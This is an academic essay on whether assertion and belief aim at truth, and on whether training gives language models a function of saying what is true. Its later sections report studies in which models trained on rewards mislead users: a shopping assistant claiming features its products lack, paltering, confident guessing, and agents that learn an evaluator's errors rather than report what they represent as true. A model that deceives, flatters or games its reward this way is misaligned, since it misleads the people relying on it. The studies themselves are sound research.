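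Some philosophers use this connection to explain why assertions are answerable to truth. On their view, the basic rule is to assert only what one believes, and any stricter standards come from the standards for belief. This works well for Carla's original mistake of sincerely telling the stranger the wrong time. It is less convincing for Dev, who has no belief about the number of stars. If the number is odd, his statement is false even though he has no false belief about it. A defender can reply that Dev presented himself as having a belief that would have been false. But Emma can reject the statement as false even if she knows about the payment and never thought Dev believed what he said.

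### What the practice of asserting is for

Peter Graham, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp explain assertion by its function, the way we explain why hearts exist. Hearts pump blood, which keeps animals alive, and this is why there are still animals with hearts. Similarly, people go on telling each other things partly because hearers believe them, and hearers go on believing what they hear because it is true often enough to be useful. Graham holds that the function of assertion is to give hearers true beliefs. Simion and Kelp hold that it is to give them knowledge, and they derive Williamson's rule from this, since speakers who know what they assert can reliably pass that knowledge on.

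On these accounts, Carla's lie has a function that it fails to fulfil, just as a diseased heart does. Her intention to deceive doesn't change this, because the function comes from the history of the practice, not from her plans. The same is true of Dev. The million dollars explains why he made this statement, but not why people make and believe statements at all.

Speakers often gain from deceiving their hearers, so a functional account has to explain why they don't do it so often that hearers stop listening. Graham answers that social norms deter them. People criticise and distrust those who say false things, so speakers usually have a selfish reason to get things right. Marsili likewise thinks that assertions stay informative partly because speakers risk their reputations. People therefore tell the truth partly out of self-interest. Truth-telling can still have the function of informing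 people, as long as what speakers gain or lose depends, on the whole, on whether what they say is true.

It is difficult to establish the function of assertion because statements do more than inform hearers. They also sell products and keep friends company, and these uses too may help explain why people keep making them. Turri has suggested that the function of assertion is to express knowledge. Schiller thinks its function is to signal that speakers can be relied on to act as though something is true, and to encourage the same reliability in others. On that view, sharing information is more like a side effect.

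A function also doesn't by itself give anyone a right to complain. A heart that stops pumping has failed at its function but hasn't wronged anyone. To explain why Emma may hold Dev responsible, a functional account needs to add social norms like those Graham describes or commitments like those Marsili describes.

### Cappelen's denial

Herman Cappelen doubts that there is any such thing as assertion for these theories to explain. In 2011 he argued that people simply say things, and that their hearers sometimes expect knowledge, sometimes a reasonable opinion, and sometimes only an interesting suggestion. On his view, none of these standards is essential to saying something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such critics think that general norms of cooperation and rationality are enough to explain the norms that apply when people say things.

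Several of the examples fit this view well. The standard of evidence for a remark about the curry depends on who is going to eat it, and debaters may defend theses that everybody knows they reject. The comparison with chess also favours Cappelen. Chess moves would not exist without the rules of chess, but if people stopped expecting one another to speak only from knowledge, they could apparently go on telling each other about trains much as before.

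But it is harder to imagine people telling each other about trains if nobody could object that what they said was false. They might still utter sentences about trains, as actors do, but a passenger could not learn from them when to be on the platform. This suggests that at least one important kind of saying is essentially answerable to truth, even if the amount of evidence it requires varies. Cappelen could reply that people are answerable for the truth of what they say only because others rely on it, so there is no need for a special act with its own norm. That would explain the stranger's complaint about his missed train, but it does not so easily explain why Dev's statement would be wrong even if Emma laughed at it and nobody else relied on it, unless "wrong" just means "false".

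### The version that survives the liar

If "assertion aims at truth" means that everyone who asserts something intends to say something true, Carla and Dev are both counterexamples, since Carla lies and Dev doesn't care whether he is right. Grice's conditions allow for Carla's lie only because they don't require the speaker to aim at truth.

Lies are not counterexamples to a rule requiring truth, because liars simply break the rule. The rule is less plausible for other reasons, since it implies that Francesca asserted improperly and that Dev would have asserted properly if he happened to be right. The most defensible version combines Marsili's two proposals: an assertion is correct only if it is true, and whoever makes it has to answer for its truth, whatever they hoped to achieve by making it. The functional accounts are compatible with this and help explain why people have such a practice,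 but the claim about correctness does not depend on knowing which function assertion has.

A payoff therefore affects assertion differently from belief. Dev could not settle the question about the stars by thinking about the money, so the money could not directly give him a belief. It can give him a good reason to make a statement. But if Emma asks whether the statement is true, he faces the question about the stars again, and the money still doesn't help him answer it.

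## Whether training can give a system the function of saying what is true

The function of a heart is to pump blood, although nobody designed it and it follows no rules. If truth is the function of belief or assertion in this sense, something could aim at truth without intending anything or grasping any norm. Language models might have such a function because training shapes them by trial and error, somewhat as natural selection shaped hearts.

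### How selection gives something a function

A heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, which is useful to doctors, but that is not its function. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain the difference by evolutionary history. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring with similar hearts, and the noise made no difference to this. On Neander's 1991 definition, which Cappelen and Dever quote in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), an organ's function is to do what earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it.

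A function comes from a thing's history, not its present performance, so something can have a function it rarely fulfils. In Millikan's example, sperm cells have the function of fertilising eggs, though almost none do.

Selection and learning can also give states inside an animal the function of carrying information. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges. Natural selection kept these neurons because their firing correlated with real edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge. Smoke also carries information about fire, but smoke from a smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything, because nothing selected smoke for indicating fire.

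Belief could have truth as its function in the same way. Some of Ana's ancestors believed that there was water behind a hill, and found it there because the belief was true. Over generations, the mechanisms that formed such beliefs persisted partly because the beliefs were often true. The same mechanisms lead Ana to believe that it is raining when she hears drops on the window. If the drops come from a hose, her belief fails at its function. Ana doesn't need to intend anything about the weather for her belief to have this function, and neither does a toddler or a dog.

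Natural selection, however, favours true beliefs only insofar as they are useful. A tendency to form certain beliefs can be useful because some of them are true, even if most are false. A rabbit that takes every rustle for a fox may be wrong nineteen times out of twenty, but the tendency persisted because of the one time there was a fox. Flattering opinions are harder to explain in terms of truth. If people who overestimated their popularity did better because they overestimated it, selection favoured a mechanism for producing falsehoods. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Debunking Doxastic Transparency*, argues that people form beliefs in too wide a range of ways for it to be adequate to treat the mechanisms of belief formation as concerned solely with truth. A defender could reply that truth is the function of most of these mechanisms, but then truth would not be part of what makes every belief a belief.

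### Why a function alone does not stop a bribe

Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Explaining Doxastic Transparency*, uses a biological function of belief-forming mechanisms to explain transparency, the way the question of whether to believe something gives way to the question of whether it is true. The explanation doesn't require believers to pursue a goal or apply a norm. When Dev considers whether the number of stars is even, these mechanisms respond to what looks like evidence, and the million dollars doesn't. A night with the numerologists can still affect him, because bad arguments sometimes look like evidence. If the number turns out to be odd, his belief has failed at its function even though it earned him the money.

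Sullivan-Bissett accepts that, on this account, the bribe's failure is contingent. A creature with a different history might have beliefs and form them for money. Williams would have objected, but his argument that nobody could believe at will did not succeed, so a contingent explanation may be enough.

A more serious weakness is that a mechanism's function does not determine what can interfere with it. Selection gave both the lungs and the heart their functions, but people can hold their breath to win a bet and can't stop their hearts to win one. The difference lies in how the nervous system controls the two organs. Similarly, the way Dev's mind forms beliefs protects them from the money. Selection for truth may explain why he has that kind of mind, but a language model could have the function of saying what is true without having any such protection.

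### Hofweber and colleagues' argument about base models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask which language models could have beliefs. They grant for the sake of argument that states inside a model can represent the world. Imagining also represents the world, so belief requires something more. Their argument has these steps:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, as it is not for imagining.
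2. The states inside a language model are correct insofar as they help the model do what it is supposed to do.
3. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is supposed to give each possible next token the probability that its training text supports.
4. So the states inside a base model are correct insofar as they help it predict text.
5. This holds even if they form a model of the world, because an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world might be the most efficient way to learn the text. The picture would then be false but would do its job.
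6. So truth is not the standard of correctness for any state of a base model, and none of them is a belief.
7. Training that rewards truthful answers changes what the model is supposed to do. It can therefore make truth a standard for the model's states, and these can become beliefs.

Suppose travel bloggers tend to call Sydney the capital of Australia, while encyclopedias name Canberra. The best base model would predict "Sydney" in a blog and "Canberra" in an encyclopedia. If it relied on a false picture of Australian government to do this, its training would not penalize that picture as long as the predictions were good.

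The move from the fourth step to the sixth is questionable, because a part can have a more specific function than the whole. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, yet neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because detecting edges is how they helped animals reproduce. If the overall standard were the only one, what we call human beliefs would be correct insofar as they helped people reproduce, so people would have no beliefs either. A base model could likewise contain a state with the function of representing Canberra as the capital, provided that the state helps to predict text because it is accurate. This seems possible, since a model that has to predict parliamentary reports, maps and embassy addresses will usually predict them better if it represents the real capital rather than an invented one.

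Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a base model is no worse off for making an error that the writers of its training text share. Someone who believes that a poisonous mushroom is safe may die even if all her neighbours believe it too, but a base model trained on the neighbours' cookbooks would get a smaller penalty for repeating the error than for correcting it. So truth matters less directly to a base model's states than to human beliefs, though some of those states may still have truth as a standard.

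The seventh step depends on what the rewards respond to. Hofweber and colleagues note that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. They think a camera could make a model's states answerable to truth, but they similarly worry that it might connect those states only to how things appear. The same worry applies to human eyes, yet people have beliefs, so an indirect connection to truth may be enough.

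They also suggest that a model trained only on text could have beliefs if its developers chose the text for being true, but not if the text merely happened to be true. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection confers the function. Suppose two companies train identical models on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is cheap. Training would adjust both models in exactly the same way. If only the first model has beliefs, the difference must come from its developers' purposes, and a function that comes from people's purposes is not a selected function.

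Hofweber and colleagues think that logical consistency is a requirement for models trained to be truthful, but not for base models. Texts on the internet contradict one another, so a base model that reproduces the contradictions is doing what it is supposed to do. But if a model's states are supposed to be true, and it represents the last train as leaving both at ten and at eleven, at least one of those states fails to meet that standard.

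### Whether it is enough to learn from people who try to speak truly

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also distinguish base models from models with further training, but they ask about outputs instead of internal states. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions, meaning that they are supposed to describe the world correctly. Base models don't meet this requirement. Models fine-tuned for "correctness" or "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what sources support) may meet it. But Butlin and Viebahn think these models still can't assert anything, because people cannot sanction them.

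An output can have a descriptive function even if whatever produced it has no beliefs. A station's departure board, for example, has the function of describing when trains leave, though it has no beliefs. Butlin and Viebahn could therefore be right about some fine-tuned models even if Hofweber and colleagues are wrong to think that such models might have beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever think that learning from human text is already enough to give a model the aim of truth. They rule out natural selection as the source of this aim because ChatGPT has no ancestors or genes. They find design a poor fit too, because programmers write the training code but don't choose the billions of numbers it produces, and need too much text to select it carefully. They instead propose a source they call developmental history. Each round of training largely preserves a model's numbers if they score well on the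 training data and changes them more if they score badly. Cappelen and Dever think it would be unacceptably anthropocentric to hold that feedback from evolution can create aims but feedback from training cannot.

Cappelen and Dever argue that the resulting aim is truth by appealing to the intentions of the people who wrote the training text. Millions of writers each tried to say something true, so most of the text is true, and training on it produced a model whose output is largely true. Cappelen and Dever compare this with the way children absorb truthful habits from the speech around them. They also make the stronger claim that the writers' intentions are part of what makes truth the model's aim, as well as being among the causes of that aim.

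These two parts of the account do not fit together well. A base model's training score depends on whether it predicted what the writer wrote, not on whether the writer meant to be accurate. A photocopier at Ana's station copies timetables whose compilers tried to get the times right, so most of its copies are accurate. But a photocopier that corrected a misprint would be copying badly. Similarly, where a writer mistakenly put "Sydney", a base model gets a larger penalty for predicting "Canberra" than for predicting "Sydney". If developmental history determines the aim, the aim seems to be matching the text.

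Cappelen and Dever could answer that children also pick up their parents' errors and still come to aim at truth. But children later have experiences that can expose those errors, such as missing a train because their parents were wrong about the timetable. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes how a model trained on text can inherit the effects of the many corrections writers and editors have made to that text, but has no way to detect a new error after training unless it has tools. If the railway moves the last train from eleven to ten, the model will still give the time as eleven. A model that can look up the current timetable, or run the code it has written and read the error messages, can correct some of its mistakes.

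Reynolds's distinction supports part of what Cappelen and Dever say. The facts did influence the model's output, through people who cared about them. But a heart's thumping also has a history that involves pumping, and thumping is still not the heart's function. The influence of the facts gives the model the function of saying what is true only if that influence helps explain why training kept the model as it is.

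Cappelen and Dever also discuss an objection from the philosopher Emma Borg, who points out that language models produce plausible falsehoods alongside truths and then fabricate evidence for the falsehoods. She concludes that "the norm of LLM outputs is plausibility not truth." On this view, the outputs are meaningful but are not assertions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and irrational and talk bullshit, yet most theorists still think that people aim at truth. They grant that models may go wrong in different ways, but see no good reason to treat the human ways as special.

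This is a good reply to the objection that models say too many false things, since sperm cells show that something can have a function it almost always fails to perform. But Borg's claim is about which standard the falsehoods violate. A person who makes up a source violates the standard for assertion, whereas a model that makes up a convincing source meets its standard if that standard is plausibility. Deciding between the two standards requires looking at which one training favours when they conflict. A falsehood that human raters find convincing scores as high as a true answer, which supports Borg. Models trained against an answer key get no credit for being convincing, so Borg's description fits them less well.

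### An answer key with twenty errors

Answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 geography questions, using a key in which 20 answers are wrong. A program awards one point for each answer that matches the key and nothing for any other answer. A model that always gave the true answer would score 980 points, while one that always matched the key would score 1,000 and say 20 false things. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so it somewhat favours matching the key. This raises the question of whether the trained model's function is to say what is true or to agree with the key.

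It matters how the errors arose. Suppose first that a typist made 20 random slips. A model trained repeatedly on the same questions could memorise the slips, but this would not help it with other questions. On new questions from the same typist, true answers would earn 0.98 points on average, and no other strategy could do better, because nobody can predict a random slip.

Suppose the compiler of the key thought that a country's capital is always its largest city. All 20 errors concern countries where this is false, so the key gives Sydney for Australia, Istanbul for Turkey and Toronto for Canada. A model can learn to name the largest city in such cases, which earns it the other 20 points. If users later ask it 100 new questions of the same kind, it will give 100 false answers.

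On a strict reading of the selected-function theory, the model's function is agreement with the key in both cases. If someone changed the key's answer for Peru from Lima to Cusco, "Cusco" would earn the points, although Lima would still be the capital. If Peru moved its capital and nobody updated the key, "Lima" would still earn the points. Truth affects the score only through the key. This reasoning would apply even to a key without errors, so no training of this kind could give a model the function of saying what is true.

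But a similar argument would show that no animal's state has the function of indicating food. Frogs snap at flies because certain cells in their visual system fire, and these cells fire at any small, dark, moving thing, including a flicked pellet. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the firing represents. Millikan argues that it represents food, because frogs survived only when they swallowed food, while Neander argues that it represents small, dark, moving things, because that is what the cells can detect.

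On Millikan's approach, whether the model has the function of saying what is true seems to depend on who uses its answers. During training the only user is the scoring program, and an answer succeeds if it agrees with the answer key. But if developers later keep the versions that people find reliable, the truth of the answers starts to explain why those versions persist. Neander's approach focuses on the parts of the model. A part that works out capitals from what the model has learned about governments was rewarded for getting capitals right, so its function is plausibly to give the true answer. If another part substitutes the largest city when the key's compiler would have done so, its function is to match the compiler's mistakes. The model could learn to match random mistakes only by memorising them.

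Other philosophers think a system gets its function from people's purposes. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model has the function of producing true sentences relevant to users' queries because its programmers designed it to do so. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes "deployment functions", which a system has if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. On this account, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever task it was trained on.

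This proposal has an answer to Cappelen and Dever's point that programmers do not choose the numbers inside a model. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because of minerals that the Romans knew nothing about. The minerals still had the function of strengthening the concrete, since they contributed to what the Romans wanted it for. Similarly, a part of a language model can have a function because it contributes to what people use the model for, even if they don't know the part exists. On this proposal, the model trained on the faulty key is supposed to tell people the truth, and it malfunctions when it answers "Sydney".

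The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a weaker notion of function, on which a part's function is just the role it plays in some ability of the whole. The part that substitutes the largest city contributes to the system's ability to score well but interferes with its ability to inform people. Neither fact implies that the part is supposed to do one or the other, so this notion can't explain why a false answer is a mistake. The table compares how the accounts seem to apply to the example.

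| What gives the model its function | Random slips | Largest-city errors |
|---|---|---|
| What earned points for the model as a whole | Agreement with the key | Agreement with the key |
| What earned points for each part | Truth, apart from memorised slips | Truth for some parts, agreement for others |
| The intentions of the people who wrote the key | Truth | Truth |
| The purposes of designers and users | Truth | Truth |
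| The role of a part in an ability | Depends on the ability | Depends on the ability |

The third row extends Cappelen and Dever's account from writers of training text to the compiler, who was also trying to give true answers. Its verdict, like the fourth row's, is truth however the model works inside, so neither row can show that the model has beliefs. As Hofweber and colleagues observe, people can learn about the world from a dictionary, but it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything, even though its makers intended it to be accurate. A function that comes from people's purposes may be enough to make outputs descriptive in Butlin and Viebahn's sense. The second row is more relevant to belief because its verdict depends on how the model arrived at its answers.

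### When a system can learn the evaluator's mistakes

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results that bear on the example. They study how developers could train a system to report what it believes about things the developers can't observe. In their setup, an agent answers questions and earns a reward when its answer matches an evaluator's best guess. They call the agent honest if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world, and an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer that the evaluator would think true.

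The first result concerns mistakes that the agent can learn. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth. The largest-city errors are learnable and random slips are not. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator. The result rests on several assumptions:

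- The agent is ideal, in that it earns the highest expected reward under every change of circumstances.
- It makes a single decision, which affects nothing except its reward, and no one way of answering is best in all circumstances.
- The agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both.
- The agent observes enough to work out the truth. The proof needs this to show that the agent's false answers differ from what it believes.

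In the example, the truthful agent scores only 980 points, so an agent with the highest possible score says "Sydney". The theorem implies that an agent this robustly capable must have an accurate model of its environment, including Australia, so it says "Sydney" even though its own model represents that answer as false.

The second result applies when the training feedback contains no errors. Suppose the developers replace the 20 faulty items with questions about countries whose largest city is the capital. The compiler is right about those, so truthful answers and answers that match the compiler's opinion now both earn 1,000 points. They still differ on questions outside the key, such as the capital of Australia, which the compiler would say is Sydney. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would err in some situation outside training, and the training method does not favor one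 agent over another when both do equally well in training, the method may produce an evaluation simulator.

This result shows that the outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods may not be indifferent in the required sense. They might favour the simpler of two equally successful systems, and an evaluator's opinions can be harder to predict than the facts. But "name the largest city" is a very simple rule. Experiments are needed to find out how often rewards actually lead models away from the truth.

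The theorems are about an agent's answers, not its function. On the deployment view, an evaluation simulator still has the function of telling people the truth, but fails at it. On the selected-function view, a perfect score does not show that a model has this function, even if the answer key is perfect, because the honest agent and the simulator have the same record of 1,000 points. They differ only in that the honest agent earned its points by working out the capitals and reporting them, while the simulator worked out what the key's compiler would say.

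A system could match the compiler's errors just by naming the largest city, without representing the real capital. The simulator in the first theorem, however, is capable enough to have an accurate model of its environment, in which Canberra is the capital. Friedl and colleagues use "belief" for whatever the agent's model of the world represents, without claiming that this is belief in a richer sense. If the agent has this model because accuracy helps it adapt to changed circumstances, the state that represents Canberra as the capital could have truth as its function, even though the agent answers "Sydney". In this respect the agent resembles Dev, who could be paid to say something he could not directly make himself believe.

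## What experiments show about rewards and truthfulness

Friedl and colleagues' theorems concern ideal agents, so they do not show how much real rewards make what a language model says differ from what it represents as true. Researchers have tested this by training small models under different rewards and comparing the results.

### Training an assistant to please shoppers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant trained with rewards for satisfying its users. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it.

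To measure indifference of this kind, Liang and colleagues compare two quantities. One is the probability *p* that a model gives to a statement's being true, which they estimate from its answer to a multiple-choice question. The other is the model's explicit claim *y*, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where

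*r* = (mean *p* when *y* = 1 − mean *p* when *y* = 0) / (standard deviation of *p*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true. This *r* is an ordinary correlation between *p* and *y*.

Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two phones having 5G, and 0.1 to each of two others. If it says the first two have 5G and the others don't, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it says the reverse, *r* is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it says that only one phone from each pair has 5G, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

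The main experiment used 1,200 shopping scenarios. In each, a user chooses among three products, sees only their prices, and asks the assistant about a feature such as 5G. The researchers made three versions of every scenario. In one, the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature; in another, that it didn't; and in the third, the data didn't settle the question. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, a small open model from Meta. Liang and colleagues also tested the older Llama-2-7b.

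| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature, before training on satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the facts in the data and the assistant's claims, measured by Cramér's V, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Cramér's V is 0 when the claims are unrelated to the facts and 1 when the facts completely determine the claims. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and the share of responses that earned the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

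Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. The model had access to the product data both before and after training. When they compared its claims with its multiple-choice answers, they also found that the trained model often claimed a product had a feature to which it gave a low probability. If training had simply made it overestimate the products, those probabilities would have risen along with the claims.

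This supports the claim that training weakened the link between what the model represented and what it said, but it is weaker evidence of indifference in Frankfurt's sense. The trained assistant still denied the feature in 25.8% of cases where the product lacked it, against 1.2% where the product had it. Most of its errors also told shoppers what they hoped to hear. A salesman who tells the truth when it will please and lies when it won't would produce the same pattern, and he has to keep track of the truth to do so. He and someone who is partly indifferent could have the same index. If the assistant in the phone example says yes about every phone except one of the unlikely pair, its index is 0.42, whether it is partly indifferent or acting like the salesman.

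Some of the damage came from true statements. Liang and colleagues call misleading people with literal truths "paltering", as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its risks. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent in the shopping scenarios, and its estimated effect on how well users chose worsened from −0.49 to −0.89 on the researchers' scale. An assistant could therefore assert only truths and still mislead people by what it implied. On two other benchmarks, covering advice and political questions, paltering and three other kinds of misleading language rose by only about 4% to 10%.

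### What a guess is worth

Developers often grade models on questions with known answers, so that charm earns no reward. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the usual grading rewards guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.3 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the answer has any chance of being right, even 1%.

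Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses 3 points. The expected score from answering is now 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain. In general, if the chance of being right is *p* and the penalty for an error is *L* points, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). For a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%.

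Kalai and colleagues compare language models with students who bluff in exams. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Companies choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so they can end up favouring models that guess, even if nobody trains a model on the benchmarks.

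In 2026 the same team published a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They put 4,326 short factual questions to two OpenAI models. The older one, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Ordinary grading, which counts only correct answers, ranks o4-mini higher. Subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini an average of −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

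The researchers then told both models to give their best guess even when unsure. GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong answers to 76.7%, so it gave nearly ten extra wrong answers for every extra correct one. The researchers had changed only the prompt, not the model. Its answers resemble Dev's phone call to Emma more than his belief about the stars, in that a stated payoff was enough to change them.

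Models can also guess when they would score better by abstaining. In February 2026, researchers gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how abstentions would be scored. All four abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. With incentives equivalent to a penalty of 3 for each error, every model scored below zero, which is worse than it would have scored by never answering.

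The follow-up also shows why developers may hesitate to fix this. All four models made fewer errors when they were asked each question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. But this method reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would lower its rank on most leaderboards. When the questions included an explicit incentive equivalent to a penalty of 1, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

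The comparison between OpenAI's two models doesn't establish that accuracy-only rewards cause guessing, because the models differ in many other ways. Experiments that change only the reward provide better evidence.

### Rewarding stated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and its confidence that the answer was right. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0. The reward was this score minus the squared difference between the score and the stated confidence. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.8² = −0.64.

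If the answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.09. If it reports 100%, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Reporting the true probability *p* always gives the highest expected reward, which is *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

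The table compares this rule with others for the same 30% chance. Its last column covers both abstaining and giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. For rules that score confidence, the stated confidence there is zero.

| Reward | Answer at 100% confidence | Answer at 30% confidence | Abstain, or answer wrongly at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correctness minus squared error | −0.4 | 0.09 | 0 |
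| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −1.1 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Minus squared error, with nothing for correctness | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

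| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Adding a score for confidence to the reward almost eliminated this error, with little loss of accuracy. In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the reward for correctness alone.

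*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared more rewards on three small models, including Google's Gemma 4. Training on correctness alone generally produced the most overconfident models. The combined reward kept accuracy about the same and improved calibration.

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for accurate confidence but none for correctness. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions, because a model can earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it (last row of the table). Some of the trained model's responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

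Doubling the weight on confidence had a subtler effect. Answering then raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above one half. On the questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones, which suggests that the model had learned to give up selectively. This reward did no harm on one set of mathematics problems, but accuracy collapsed on another.

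A model's confidence can be accurate even if the people who rely on its answers never see it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that gives 50 answers at 70% confidence and gets 35 right, so its calibration is perfect. But if users see only "The answer is X" each time, they have no warning that 15 of the answers are false. Rewarding stated confidence meets this objection only if users see the confidence too.

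### Rewarding a verdict that nobody can check

Some true answers are harder to verify than the corresponding false ones. For example, a test can show that a program has a fault, but passing every available test doesn't show that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) built an experiment around this asymmetry. They showed models short Python functions, half of which contained an inserted fault. A model could answer "correct", which always earned a fixed reward, or "buggy", which earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed.

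Suppose that the inputs a model suggests expose a program's fault 70% of the time, which is close to the starting rates of the two models in this experiment. If an input that works earns 1 point, calling a faulty program "buggy" earns 0.7 points on average. The model then does better by being honest if "correct" earns 0.5 points, and by bluffing if it earns 0.9. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that models would stay honest wherever the honest verdict earned more on average at the start of training. They tested this in seven conditions, using programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run collapsed in the conditions where the honest verdict initially earned more. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up honest in 20% or fewer of the relevant cases.

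Just below the threshold, the result depended on whether the reward was tied to the quality of the model's work. In the logic puzzles, a model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. If it answered no, it had to list everything that did follow. One reward depended on whether the list was valid. The other was given at random, at a rate that matched the model's initial success, so the two were worth the same at the start of training. In four runs with the first reward, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the models got better at producing valid lists. In all four runs with the random reward, honesty collapsed.

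Before reward training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. After honesty had collapsed in one group of puzzles, the probe could still distinguish conclusions that followed from those that didn't. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses a weakness of such tests: when a model answers truthfully, a probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than the truth. This worry has little force here, because after the collapse the models called almost every conclusion derivable. A probe that only predicted their answers could not have separated the derivable conclusions from the rest. The finding therefore supports Liang and colleagues' conclusion with a method that doesn't rely on the model's own answers.

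Raising the reward for the honest verdict does not always help. When "buggy" was worth three times as much as "correct" at the start, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of the sound programs correct. The reward stopped them from calling faulty programs correct, but it also led them to report faults that sound programs didn't have.

### The charge that models are indifferent to truth

"ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 article by the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, distinguishes soft bullshit, speech produced without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims. DeVilling applies Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to training on human ratings. Raters prefer fluent, confident and complete replies and mark down admissions of ignorance, so training produces a system that speaks as if it knows. On this account the indifference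 to truth lies in the reward and requires no intention to deceive. DeVilling writes that in the resulting reward landscape "truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer does not raise its score.

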